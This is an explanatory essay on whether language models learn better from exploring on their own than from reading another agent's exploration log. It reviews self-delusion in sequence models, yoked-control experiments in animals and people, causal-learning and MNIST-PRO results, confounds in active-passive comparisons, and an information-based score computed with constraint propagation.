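### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A reader who ignores an informed explorer's choices discards evidence. A model can make the opposite mistake by treating choices, including its own, as evidence when they are not. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how this can happen to sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence.

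Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The rule "the opened box has the prize" is correct for the expert. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks either box with probability one half. Suppose it picks box 1. If it then updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in box 1, when the right probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to leave the terms for the model's own actions out of the calculation, so that the model learns only from what happens next. They write such actions as do(*a*), a notation for something set from outside rather than observed.

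The mistake can also make a model raise its estimate of an option after a bad result. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert at five slot machines, who plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Suppose the model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and gets no payout. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to about 8%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%.

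Ortega and colleagues ran both versions for 20 rounds, three times each. With the mistake, one run played the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, another mostly played a different wrong machine, and the third found the best one. Without the mistake, all three runs were mostly playing the best machine by the end. These six runs illustrate how the mistake can mislead an agent, but they are too few to measure how often it does.

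Ortega and Braun (2009) made this point before large language models existed, in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. They compare it to a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to the real data as if they were new evidence. But if she passes the simulated data on and new data come back in response, she can learn from the response.

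A language model learns largely from text by people who knew things that they didn't write down. In such text, somebody who walks straight to the study for a lamp usually knows that the lamp is there. A model that has gone to the study on a guess could likewise take its own step as evidence that the lamp is there. How often this happens in practice is unclear, because Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the error in small models that they specified by hand. They expect it to be negligible when observations reveal a lot about whatever is hidden. In Theory of Space, where each look lists or shows the visible objects, the error should therefore matter mainly for beliefs about places that the model hasn't seen. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can remove the error if an expert reveals what it would have done at each point in the model's own run.

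The error can also occur in passive protocols, where a model could just as easily mistake a script's moves for those of somebody who knew the flat. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the error affects the active and passive scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### What a gap can and cannot show

In self-replay, an evaluator gives a model the complete log of its own earlier exploration and asks the same questions again. A perfect reasoner would answer equally well both times. If the model's scores differ by more than chance, either it reasoned imperfectly in at least one of the conditions or the presentation differed, such as in the format of the log, but the gap alone doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people and animals who explored actively understood space better than others who passively received identical observations.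 These findings don't contradict the cancellation argument, which applies only to perfect reasoners.

Even a perfect reasoner can score differently when the evidence differs. With four boxes and an ignorant explorer, a perfect reasoner will name the right box one time in three after seeing one empty box and one time in two after seeing two, a gap of 17 points without any fault in the reasoning. GPT-5.2's 18-point gap in the text world also compares results from different evidence, its own histories and STRATEGIST's logs. Some of that gap would remain even if GPT-5.2 reasoned perfectly from both. Finding out how much requires measuring how well a perfect reasoner could score using GPT-5.2's own histories.

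## Does choosing help when the evidence is the same?

A perfect reasoner would draw the same conclusions from the same observations whether or not it had chosen them. People, animals and language models reason imperfectly, so only experiments can show whether choosing helps them. The standard tool is the yoked control, in which one learner receives exactly the observations that another learner's choices produced. If the learner who chose does better, the content of the evidence can't explain the difference.

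Researchers use the word "yoked" for two different arrangements. In some experiments, the yoked learner watches a partner's actions and their results, much as a model does when it reads an observation log. In others, the yoked learner also acts, but receives the results of the partner's actions instead of its own. This second learner loses both the freedom to choose and any connection between its actions and what happens next.

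### Kittens, dogs and a flaw in the design

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, which pulled the other around. The passenger couldn't walk but saw much the same things. Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow side and an apparent drop. The walkers distinguished the two sides, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

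Hein and colleagues later found a similar difference between the two eyes of a single kitten. It saw with one eye while moving about and with the other while riding, and it passed the test only with the eye it had used while moving. Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result, though, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues proposed that the original passengers may have failed for lack of attention rather than lack of movement. When they gave some passive kittens something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track, those kittens learned to judge depth without walking. Either way, the carousel doesn't isolate choice, because the walker both decided where to go and moved its own legs.

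Martin Seligman and Steven Maier used the other kind of yoking in 1967. They gave both dogs in each pair electric shocks of the same number and duration. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head, while its partner's panel did nothing. A day later, both could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not.

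Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, recounts an objection that Russell Church raised to yoking in 1964. Each shock ended when the dog in control pressed its panel, so the timing suited that dog better than its yoked partner. The same problem arises with exploration. Someone exploring a flat will probably stop when they feel sure where everything is. Someone watching a recording of that exploration may need another look at one of the rooms, but the recording ends where the explorer stopped. Testing more pairs doesn't help, because the mismatch always favours the one who chose.

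### Finding the way through a maze

People exploring a place usually do several things at once. *Active and passive contributions to spatial learning* (Chrastil and Warren, 2011) lists five: moving the body, sensing that movement, paying attention, deciding where to go, and mentally manipulating spatial information. In an experiment that compares explorers with people who watch a video, the video watchers may lack several of these.

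In a 1997 yoked experiment, Wilson and colleagues separated deciding from moving. Some people decided where to go in a virtual environment and pressed the keys themselves, some decided but had a partner press the keys, and others only watched. Later, these groups were about equally good at pointing to landmarks, and better than people who had never seen the environment. Patrick Péruch had found an advantage for explorers, so he and Wilson ran a joint experiment in 2002 to resolve the difference. In that experiment, people who had watched an explorer were more accurate than the explorers.

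*Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation* (Chrastil and Warren, 2013) reports a more careful test, which used a virtual hedge maze with eight objects. People wore headsets and had ten minutes to learn where the objects were. Some walked wherever they liked. An experimenter led others by the arm along the same paths, so these two groups had matching views and movements and differed only in who chose the route. Other groups rode in a wheelchair or sat and watched a video. The maze then disappeared, and each person had to walk straight from one object to where another had been. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees in direction.

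Averaged over the eight reported routes, the free walkers were off by 71 degrees and the led walkers by 68, so choosing made no measurable difference. Physically walking did seem to help. People who sat and watched a video of the same paths were off by 78 degrees. Overall, the walking groups were more accurate than the video groups, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

Choosing seemed to help more in a second experiment with the same maze (Chrastil and Warren, 2015). This time the walls stayed up, and people had to find a route through the corridors, sometimes around a new barrier. Among the first 64 participants, free walkers reached the right object on 61% of trials and led walkers on 46%. After Chrastil and Warren added 32 more walkers, the difference between free and led walkers was significant; chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in 27.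 The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because they decided to add people after seeing the first results, which, as they acknowledge, makes a false positive more likely. Among people who sat and saw the maze only through their headsets, those who steered with a keyboard did slightly better than those who watched a recording, but the difference was not significant.

If the effect is real, choosing helps people learn how places connect but not the distances and directions between them. That would make sense, because a person who has to decide on each turn of a route has a reason to notice it. But Lambey and Moffat (2025), in *Effects of Active Exploration versus Passive Observation on Spatial Learning*, call the literature "widely inconsistent".

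### Testing what makes a machine work

Choosing has helped more often in experiments on cause and effect. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who intervened to work out the structure of a causal chain picked the correct structure more often than those who only observed. Two further experiments ruled out the explanation that the interveners had received more information. *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2006) found that people learned better from data they had generated than from another learner's data. Carrying out the tests was not enough, because people who did so on instruction also learned less than those who decided for themselves.

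In 2014, Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis attributed such results to how well the tests fit the idea the learner is trying to check. Suppose one person suspects that object A makes a machine work and tests A. A yoked observer who suspects object B sees the same test but learns little about B from it. In Markant and Gureckis's own experiment, people learned to sort objects into categories, and whether choosing helped depended on the structure of the problem.

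The most direct comparison for this purpose is a recent one. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people four objects and a machine that only certain objects, called "nexioms", could switch on. Under the "any" rule, one nexiom on the machine was enough. Under the "all" rule, every nexiom had to be there. They recruited 306 adults and divided them into three groups of 102, with half of each group working under each rule:

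- Active explorers tested whatever combinations they liked and decided when to stop.
- Each yoked observer watched the tests and outcomes of one explorer.
- Each proposer suggested tests, but saw the outcomes of an explorer's tests instead.

Afterwards, everybody had to identify the nexioms and then choose between the two rules. Identifying the objects counted as correct only if the whole set was right. These are the proportions of people who answered correctly under the "all" rule:

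| Group | Objects | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yoked observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Under the "any" rule, scores were generally higher in all three groups, and the explorers again did best.

With 51 people in each row, the 24-point difference between explorers and observers in identifying objects is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The 13-point difference on the rule is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. Church's objection also applies, because the explorers stopped when they felt ready, while the observers got the same number of tests whether or not they felt ready. Online participants may also pay less attention to someone else's clicks than to their own, as the passive kittens perhaps did.

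The "all" rule can take as few tests as the "any" rule. Suppose two of the four objects are nexioms. Under the "any" rule, testing each object by itself reveals both. Under the "all" rule, four tests that each leave out a different object also reveal both, because the machine stays off exactly when the missing object is a nexiom. But people tended to start with single objects, which never switch the machine on under the "all" rule. Explorers averaged 9.6 tests under "all" and 6.4 under "any".

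Samiei and colleagues tested whether adults are bad at "all" rules. In earlier studies, adults shown a fixed set of evidence tended to prefer the "any" rule even when the evidence favoured "all", whereas preschool children readily inferred "all". Samiei and colleagues conclude that the adults failed because they couldn't explore. The contrast with those studies doesn't establish this, because the earlier experimenters had deliberately made some of the evidence ambiguous, while the explorers could test until the ambiguity was gone. Only the comparison with the yoked observers keeps the evidence the same. It supports the weaker conclusion that choosing probably helped, though nearly half the observers identified the objects without it.

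### Why did the proposers do so badly?

Samiei and colleagues added the proposers to separate planning a test from seeing its outcome. A proposer has to think about which test would be useful, just as an explorer does. If that thinking were what made exploration valuable, proposers should have done better than observers. They did far worse, although Samiei and colleagues write in their introduction that proposers did as poorly as passive learners. The proposers' score of 0.12 is about what guessing would produce. Answering yes or no at random for each object would get the whole set right one time in 16, and picking two objects at random would be right one time in six.

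Samiei and colleagues infer that learners benefit from exploring only when they see the outcomes of the tests they chose. A simpler explanation is that mismatched outcomes confuse people. Suppose objects 2 and 4 are the nexioms, and a proposer suggests testing 1 and 3. The explorer tested 2 and 4 at that point, so the proposer sees the machine switch on and would naturally conclude that 1 and 3 are the nexioms.

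Samiei and colleagues don't specify whether proposers could also see which objects the explorer had put on the machine. If they couldn't, their evidence was false, and even a perfect reasoner who took it at face value would have reached wrong conclusions. If they could, they had to keep their own suggestion separate from the test that had produced the outcome, which neither of the other groups had to do. The observers' results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people need feedback on their own tests, since observers had no such feedback and still identified the objects almost four times as often as proposers.

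A better control would have people propose a test before seeing the explorer's real test and its outcome. They would have the same evidence as the observers but would also have planned their own tests, so any difference between the two groups would have to come from the planning.

### Language models on the same kind of task

Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six language models, with 24 trials per rule. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model identified both the objects and the rule, next to the percentage of human explorers who did.

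| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| Human explorers | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4 | 46 |

GPT-5 outscored the average person under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models scored below the "top" humans on the "all" rule, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. Stronger models have since replaced all six models, and GPT-5's score leaves little room to improve on this task.

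The paper's subtitle is about who benefits from active exploration, and according to its introduction, language models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests. However, the methods describe only trials in which the models chose. Six models completed 48 of these trials each, which accounts for all 288 and leaves none in which a model read tests chosen by someone else. Without passive scores for comparison, whether choosing helps language models remains an open question.

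In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) did test models passively on a text version of the same task. The harder version had eight objects, two of which could affect the machine. A model could put one object on the machine or take one off at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects could affect it. In a separate passive test, every model read the same logs from four explorers: GPT-4o, a program that always took the most informative next step, a program that moved objects at random, and a program that favoured the objects it had moved least.

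Under the "all" rule, every model answered better with the log from the most informative program than with GPT-4o's log, so poor exploration was part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-reasoner came close to a perfect score with the program's log. GPT-4o still did worse under "all" than under "any", even though the program's logs contained enough evidence to determine the answer under both rules. GPT-4o had explored the most efficiently of the models, while DeepSeek-reasoner had sometimes explored less efficiently than the random program. So GPT-4o was better at collecting evidence and DeepSeek-reasoner was better at using it, as in the invented lamp example.

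This experiment shows that better evidence helps, but it doesn't show whether choosing helps, because the logs contained different evidence. The closest thing to a yoked comparison is GPT-4o reading logs that GPT-4o had produced. Self-replay also answers Church's objection, because it yokes a model to an identical copy of itself, which is impossible with people. Any effect of choosing may be small in this set-up, because a model that had explored received its full history again before answering. It didn't have to remember what it had done, and it answered from much the same text as a model that had only read the log.

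A model's expectations can also affect both how it explores and what it concludes. GX-Chen and colleagues compared their models with children from a 2022 study by Kosoy and colleagues. The children explored about equally under both rules, while the models tried fewer combinations and generally stopped sooner under "any". GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards "any" rules, which they also found when models drew conclusions from ambiguous evidence. Stopping sooner could simply be sensible, since testing single objects settles an "any" rule quickly. But if the bias is responsible, it lowers a model's score twice, by cutting its search short and by skewing how it interprets what it found.

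### Choosing during training

In all these tests of language models, the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The model can use the log it is given, but nothing carries over to the next run. The effect of who chooses the data can be quite different during training.

In 2021, Ostrovski and colleagues compared two agents of the same design, built to learn by trial and error. One acted, and the other trained on exactly the data that the first produced. Only the first learned the task. This is probably because an agent that acts can discover that it has overrated an action by trying it, whereas a passive agent can go on overrating an action that its partner never takes.

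Schulz adapted the dog experiment to language models, using pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In the first game, each copy chose A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward when it answered "B, then A" and rarely otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 training updates, both copies learned a new game. The copy that had controlled its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 points of expected reward.

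The yoked twin resembles Samiei and colleagues' proposers more than their observers, because it acted and then received the outcomes of somebody else's actions. Over the eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, compared with 634 for their twins. The two copies had therefore practised different things, which could explain most of the difference. Schulz checked this by training further copies on the answers that the copies with control had given, without the rewards. In the new game, the copies with control gained 3.8 points more than copies with no reward training, and the copies that had only practised their answers gained 3.4 points more. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require the model to choose anything.

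In a second experiment, Schulz removed choice by writing both copies' answers in advance, and gave both the same number of rewards. For one copy the rewards always followed the same answer, and for the other they fell at random. The copy with consistent rewards learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points. Schulz calls this an effect of "control", which in animal learning means that outcomes depend on actions. But neither copy chose its answers, and only one had a rule to learn. The experiment therefore shows that consistent rewards can speed up later learning, at least in a very small model playing simple games, but it isn't evidence that choosing helps.

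Effects like these can't create an active-passive gap during an evaluation, because the model's weights are the same in both protocols. But they could affect how large a gap the model has when the evaluation begins. A model that learned mostly from records of what people did may have had little practice noticing and correcting its own bad searches, and the passive protocol wouldn't reveal that weakness.

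## What else differs between the two conditions besides who explores?

The active and passive protocols differ in more than who chooses the observations, so the active-passive gap doesn't measure only what a model loses by choosing its own. Some of the other differences make the passive test easier or the active test harder, which widens the gap, while others narrow it.

| What differs | Effect on the gap | Control |
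|---|---|---|
| The script's log contains better evidence | Widens it | Let the model read its own log as well |
| The script's route is easier to follow | Widens it | Present the same views in a different arrangement |
| Text and image tests use different scripts | Distorts comparisons between text and images | Run one script in both |
| Only the explorer decides when to stop | Widens it if the explorer stops too soon | Fix the number of steps |
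| The log comes in one block, the exploration turn by turn | Probably widens it | Use one format for both |
| The passive model has no notes of its own | Narrows it if notes help | Replay the exploration with and without the notes |
| The explorer's mistakes stay in its context | Widens it | Blank out what the model wrote |
| The explorer has to follow action rules and plan | Widens it | Let a fresh copy of the model answer from the log |
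| Each explorer collects different evidence | Distorts comparisons between models | Swap logs between models |
| The interface changes how much the explorer sees | Either way | Keep one interface and report coverage |

A log from somebody who already knew the layout would add another difference, because the route itself could contain hints.

### Better evidence and tidier routes

In the text version of Theory of Space, STRATEGIST explores more thoroughly than any of the models, which raises the passive scores. Zhang and colleagues also ran a partial check, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro read text logs from SCOUT, the simpler script. These are the average scores in the text world:

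| Model | Own exploration | SCOUT's log | STRATEGIST's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.7 | 86.5 |

With SCOUT's log, GPT-5.2's gap shrinks from 18.4 points to 11.9, so about a third of it depended on the choice of script. Gemini's gap hardly changes, so Gemini gained little or nothing from STRATEGIST's extra evidence. SCOUT's log may still be more informative than GPT-5.2's own, so better evidence could also explain part of the remaining 11.9 points. Self-replay removes this confound.

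The same check makes the comparison between text and images fairer. With SCOUT in both worlds, GPT-5.2's gap is nearly the same, at 11.9 points in text and 11.1 in images. Its passive score falls by 27 points from text to images, compared with 33 when each world has its own script. The evidence still differs slightly between the worlds, because a picture shows distance more precisely than words like "near" and "mid".

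A script's regular route may also be easier for a language model to read than a route that doubles back, as GPT-5.2's often did. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this, for example by giving models SCOUT's views in a jumbled order.

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does show how much the arrangement of evidence can matter. It hides handwritten digits from the long-standing MNIST collection behind a grey mask. The model sees about a twelfth of the image at a time through a square window. It can move the window up, down, left or right by half the window's width, and it names the digit whenever it is ready. The easier level has one digit and a limit of 36 steps, and the harder level has two digits side by side and a limit of 78. Toh and colleagues tested ten models on 100 images per level. Most of these models read the digits easily when they can see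 the whole image. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, gets 98% of single digits and 97% of pairs right.

In one condition, the model kept its earlier glimpses as separate images, along with a list of its moves. Toh and colleagues then pasted the same glimpses into their correct places on a blank canvas and asked the same model to name the digits from the combined image. The evidence and the stopping point were unchanged. On single digits, accuracy rose by 9 to 28 points in all eight set-ups. On pairs of digits, Claude 5 Opus went from 13% to 36%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting went from 29% to 59%, though two weaker set-ups stayed at 1%.

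Pasting the glimpses together does part of the model's reasoning for it, so a tidy route would presumably help less. But many of these gains are larger than the gaps in Theory of Space, so an evaluator can't assume that presentation doesn't affect the comparison.

Toh and colleagues emphasise even larger gains from another condition, in which the models could not look back at earlier images and had to rely on written notes. With the pasted canvas, Claude 5 Opus improved from 41% to 76% on single digits and from 13% to 67% on pairs. But here the canvas also restored images the model could no longer see, so these gains combine better presentation with better memory.

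### When to stop

A model that reads a log never has to decide whether it has seen enough, unlike a model that explores. This difference is a confound if the evaluator only wants to know whether a model looks in the right places, but not if they count stopping as part of exploring, in which case it should affect the gap between the two conditions.

Bad stopping decisions can lead to wrong answers. Toh and colleagues checked 1,600 runs with two digits and found 323 in which the model answered with only one. In 238 of those, the window had never passed over any part of the other digit. These runs typically ended after about 15 of the 78 steps. The models had apparently mistaken the blank space next to the first digit for the end of the sequence.

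But more steps don't guarantee a better result. Claude 5 Sonnet averaged 43 steps on pairs when it explored in an ordinary conversation, and it got none of them right.

The SCOUT scores also weaken Zhang and colleagues' explanation that GPT-5.2 lost points in text because it stopped too soon. GPT-5.2 took more steps than SCOUT, yet it scored 12 points higher with SCOUT's log than with its own. Stopping early may have kept it from locating some objects, but it must also have used its steps less well or found its own log harder to use. If the evaluator made every model explore for as many steps as the script, stopping early would no longer contribute to the gap.

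### One block or turn by turn

An exploring model receives its observations one at a time, between its own actions. A passive model can receive a log in the same way or as one long message. Zhang and colleagues describe their passive logs as "a fixed stream of observations" and as a "pre-generated exploration history", and both descriptions fit either format. If the logs came as one message, the format could explain some of the gap.

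Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how models' performance changes when they get the same information in pieces rather than all at once, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, and split each instruction into short pieces. In one problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long he will need, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A model that hasn't yet heard about the melting might answer three hours, when the correct answer is five.

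Across 15 models, the average score with the split version was 39% lower than with the original instruction. Rewording explains little of this, because models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message. The scoring also favored the split version, since a conversation counted as a success if any of the model's attempts was correct.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best scores fell by 16%, while the difference between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Testing a model only once in each environment could therefore give a misleading score for that environment, whichever condition scores higher on average.

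It's unclear how much of this applies to exploration. Laban and colleagues' models usually had no indication of what information was still to come, and they often tried to answer too early. In Theory of Space, the model is told at the start what it has to find, and it can't answer early. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to models misunderstanding what users mean, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovers much of the loss. If that's right, the effect should be smaller with a description like "chair is front-left and near", which has no hidden intention to misread.

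The effect also varies between models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Some others lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded, and some found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) reduced the loss by training small models to respond to split instructions as they would to complete ones. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

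In MNIST-PRO, some models scored higher in an ordinary turn-by-turn conversation than when they received their past images and moves as a log at each step. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75% of single digits and 47% of pairs right in conversation, compared with 65% and 22% with the log. The other two Gemini models also did better in conversation, while the remaining seven models averaged within five points of their scores with the log. But the Gemini models also took more steps in conversation and could see their earlier thoughts, so the format itself may not explain their higher scores.

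An evaluator can remove the difference by giving the passive model the script's log turn by turn, with the script's moves in place of the model's own. Alternatively, the evaluator can give the active model its complete history in one block after it explores and before it answers, as GX-Chen and colleagues did in their causal-learning experiments.

### The model's own words

The second control makes the format the same but leaves the model's earlier thoughts and mistakes in its context. Laban and colleagues' results give an idea of how much these can matter. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 91 when it got all the pieces in one message and 59 when it got them over several turns. When a final message then repeated every piece, it scored 77, still 14 points lower than with the single message alone. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, this gap was 18 points. The models' own wrong attempts were still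 in the conversation, which is probably a large part of the reason.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly. They took 2,973 finished conversations from five models, kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model generate its last answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set, they rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 when the word was repeated to match the original length. The content of the earlier replies therefore lowered scores somewhat, and their length had almost no effect.

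Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had clearly lowered the score. In 64% of these, at least one replacement led to a better result. That figure overstates how much replacement helps, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and had picked conversations that went badly, so some would have improved on any second attempt. They checked for this with one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that replacing replies still helped more than rerunning the conversation.

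The same problem occurs when models explore. Toh and colleagues looked at 39 runs in which Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded two digits but still had trouble. In 17 of them, it had recorded a wrong digit, and in 15 of those the wrong digit remained in its final answer. Stronger models may also have this problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sinha and colleagues in which larger models relied too much on their past responses, just as smaller ones did.

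Notes can also help, and when they do, a passive model is at a disadvantage because it has none. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see all its past glimpses, writing down its thoughts raised its accuracy from 38% to 57% on single digits and from 5% to 16% on pairs. It also took about one more step on single digits, so better evidence may explain some of the increase there. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no clear benefit.

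The useful part of a model's notes may be short. Huang and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots and replaced each earlier chatbot reply with a one-sentence summary. The next response was often as good as it was with the full replies, and sometimes better. In their main comparison, though, the earlier replies came from the chatbots in the original conversations, so the models being tested were mostly reading text they had not written.

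An evaluator can test whether notes help or hurt by replaying the same exploration twice, once with the model's notes and once with them blanked out. The moves have to stay in both versions because the observations make no sense without them.

### Rules and planning

An exploring model also has to follow the rules for its actions and plan its next move while it keeps track of what it has seen. This extra work could lower its active score. In Theory of Space, the rules alone probably make little difference, because passive models also need to know them to answer the questions about moves. But only the exploring model has to plan.

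The closest thing to a measurement comes from another MNIST-PRO condition, in which the model explored with the pasted canvas in front of it and the canvas filled in as it went. On single digits, the three Gemini models did worse this way than when they received a finished canvas after exploring without one:

| Model | Canvas while exploring | Finished canvas afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 66% |
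| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 74% |

The number of steps was similar in both conditions, so the extra work of exploring may have reduced the models' accuracy. But the glimpses came from different explorations, and a model that can answer at any time may answer too early. Toh and colleagues suggest that a half-finished picture may itself be confusing. On pairs, there was no consistent difference, although the models that could see the canvas took more steps.

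To test whether planning the exploration makes an agent's answers worse, an evaluator can give the finished log to a fresh copy of the model that only has to answer questions. The explorer answers the same questions from the same log, so any difference between their answers comes from what else is in the explorer's context.

### Different evidence for each model

When each model works from evidence it collected itself, a higher score may reflect better exploration, better reasoning or both. Toh and colleagues separated the two effects by letting one model read the canvases from another's explorations. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reader got right. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting.

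| Explorer | What it kept while exploring | Read by GPT-5.6 Sol | Read by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Images | 59 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Images | not reported | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written notes only | 26 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Written notes only | not reported | 51 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the better reader, since it got more pairs right than GPT-5.6 Sol from the same canvases. When the models kept their images, GPT-5.6 Sol was the better explorer, and Gemini scored 33 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol's canvases than with its own.

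With only written notes, GPT-5.6 Sol was the worse explorer, finding both digits in 38% of its runs. Gemini got 87% of the pairs from those runs right and none of the pairs from the other runs. So which model explored better depended on what it could keep while exploring.

### The interface

Toh and colleagues measured coverage as the share of a digit's strokes that appeared in the window. On single digits, Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 57.7% when it kept its earlier images. It covered 71.7% when it lost those images and had to write down its coordinates and what it saw there, which built up a grid map.

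This condition gave the model a map, removed its images, and required it to write down its thoughts. With written thoughts and neither images nor a map, it still covered 73.8%, so the map wasn't necessary for the increase. Losing the images seems to have mattered most, since Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 steps with images only, 5.5 with images and written thoughts, and 7.2 with written thoughts only.

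With the grid map, higher coverage didn't always improve accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 38% to 53%. GPT-5.6 Terra's coverage also rose, from 71% to 81%, but its accuracy fell from 35% to 24%, perhaps because it no longer had the images to check. An interface can therefore improve a model's exploration while making its conclusions less accurate.

The size of the window had an even larger effect. With images only, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 22% of pairs right with the standard window, 74% when the window was twice as wide and high, and 3% when it was half as wide and high.

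Tools helped some models much more than others. When Gemini 3.7 Flash could write and run code, it often wrote programs to paste its glimpses together without being told to. It took nearly twice as many steps on single digits as it did in an ordinary conversation, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. With the same kind of tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on single digits rose only from 30% to 31%.

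A gap measured with one interface may therefore not hold with another. Evaluators can at least keep the images, notes and tools the same in both protocols. They can also report coverage next to accuracy, so readers can see whether changing the interface affected what the model saw.

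## How can exploration be scored without the model's own reasoning?

An evaluator can let the model explore, then give its log to a different reasoner. This is the reverse of a passive protocol, which keeps the model's reasoning and replaces its exploration. If every model's log goes to the same reasoner, any difference in the results must come from the logs. The reasoner can be a program that works out what the log implies, a program that chooses the best possible actions given the log, or another language model.

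### Counting the possibilities that remain

An ideal reasoner is a program that draws every conclusion the observations allow. In the text world of Theory of Space, Zhang and colleagues use a program close to this ideal. Like the STRATEGIST script, it keeps a list of the squares where each object could still be, and they turn the lengths of those lists into a score:

*E* = 1 − (Σ log₂ *C*ᵢ) / (*N* log₂ *M*)

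*N* is the number of objects, *M* is the number of squares where an object could be at the start, and *C*ᵢ is the number of squares still possible for object *i*. The logarithm converts these counts into bits, so halving the number of squares possible for an object is an information gain of one bit. *E* is 0 before the first observation and 1 when each object has only one possible square left.

The map is 20 squares by 20, so *M* is 400 and each object starts with 8.64 bits of uncertainty. With three objects, a chair, a lamp and a kettle, the total is 25.9 bits. The agent's first look returns "chair, front, mid" and "lamp, front-left, mid". The chair could be three or four squares straight ahead. The lamp could be one square left and two ahead, two left and two ahead, or two left and three ahead. The kettle isn't in view, so this example keeps all 400 squares possible for it, although the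 look would really rule out a few. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit for the chair, 1.58 for the lamp and 8.64 for the kettle, which gives an *E* of 0.57.

The agent then goes to the chair, turns left and gets "lamp, front, near". This is hard to use directly, because neither the lamp's position nor the chair's is certain. The program handles it with AC-3, a standard algorithm for constraint propagation. AC-3 takes each square on one object's list and checks whether the other object has at least one square that would fit the observation. If it has none, AC-3 strikes the first square out:

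1. A lamp one left and two ahead would be "front-left, near" from the nearer chair square and out of view from the farther one, so AC-3 strikes it out.
2. A lamp two left and two ahead would be "front-left, mid" from either chair square, so that goes too.
3. A lamp two left and three ahead would be "front, near" from the nearer chair square, so it stays.
4. With the lamp there, a chair four squares ahead would have produced "front-left, mid". AC-3 strikes out that chair square.

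Looking at the lamp has therefore located the chair as well. In a larger scene, the chair's position might rule out squares for other objects, so AC-3 repeats its checks until nothing changes. Only the kettle is still uncertain, and *E* is now 0.67.

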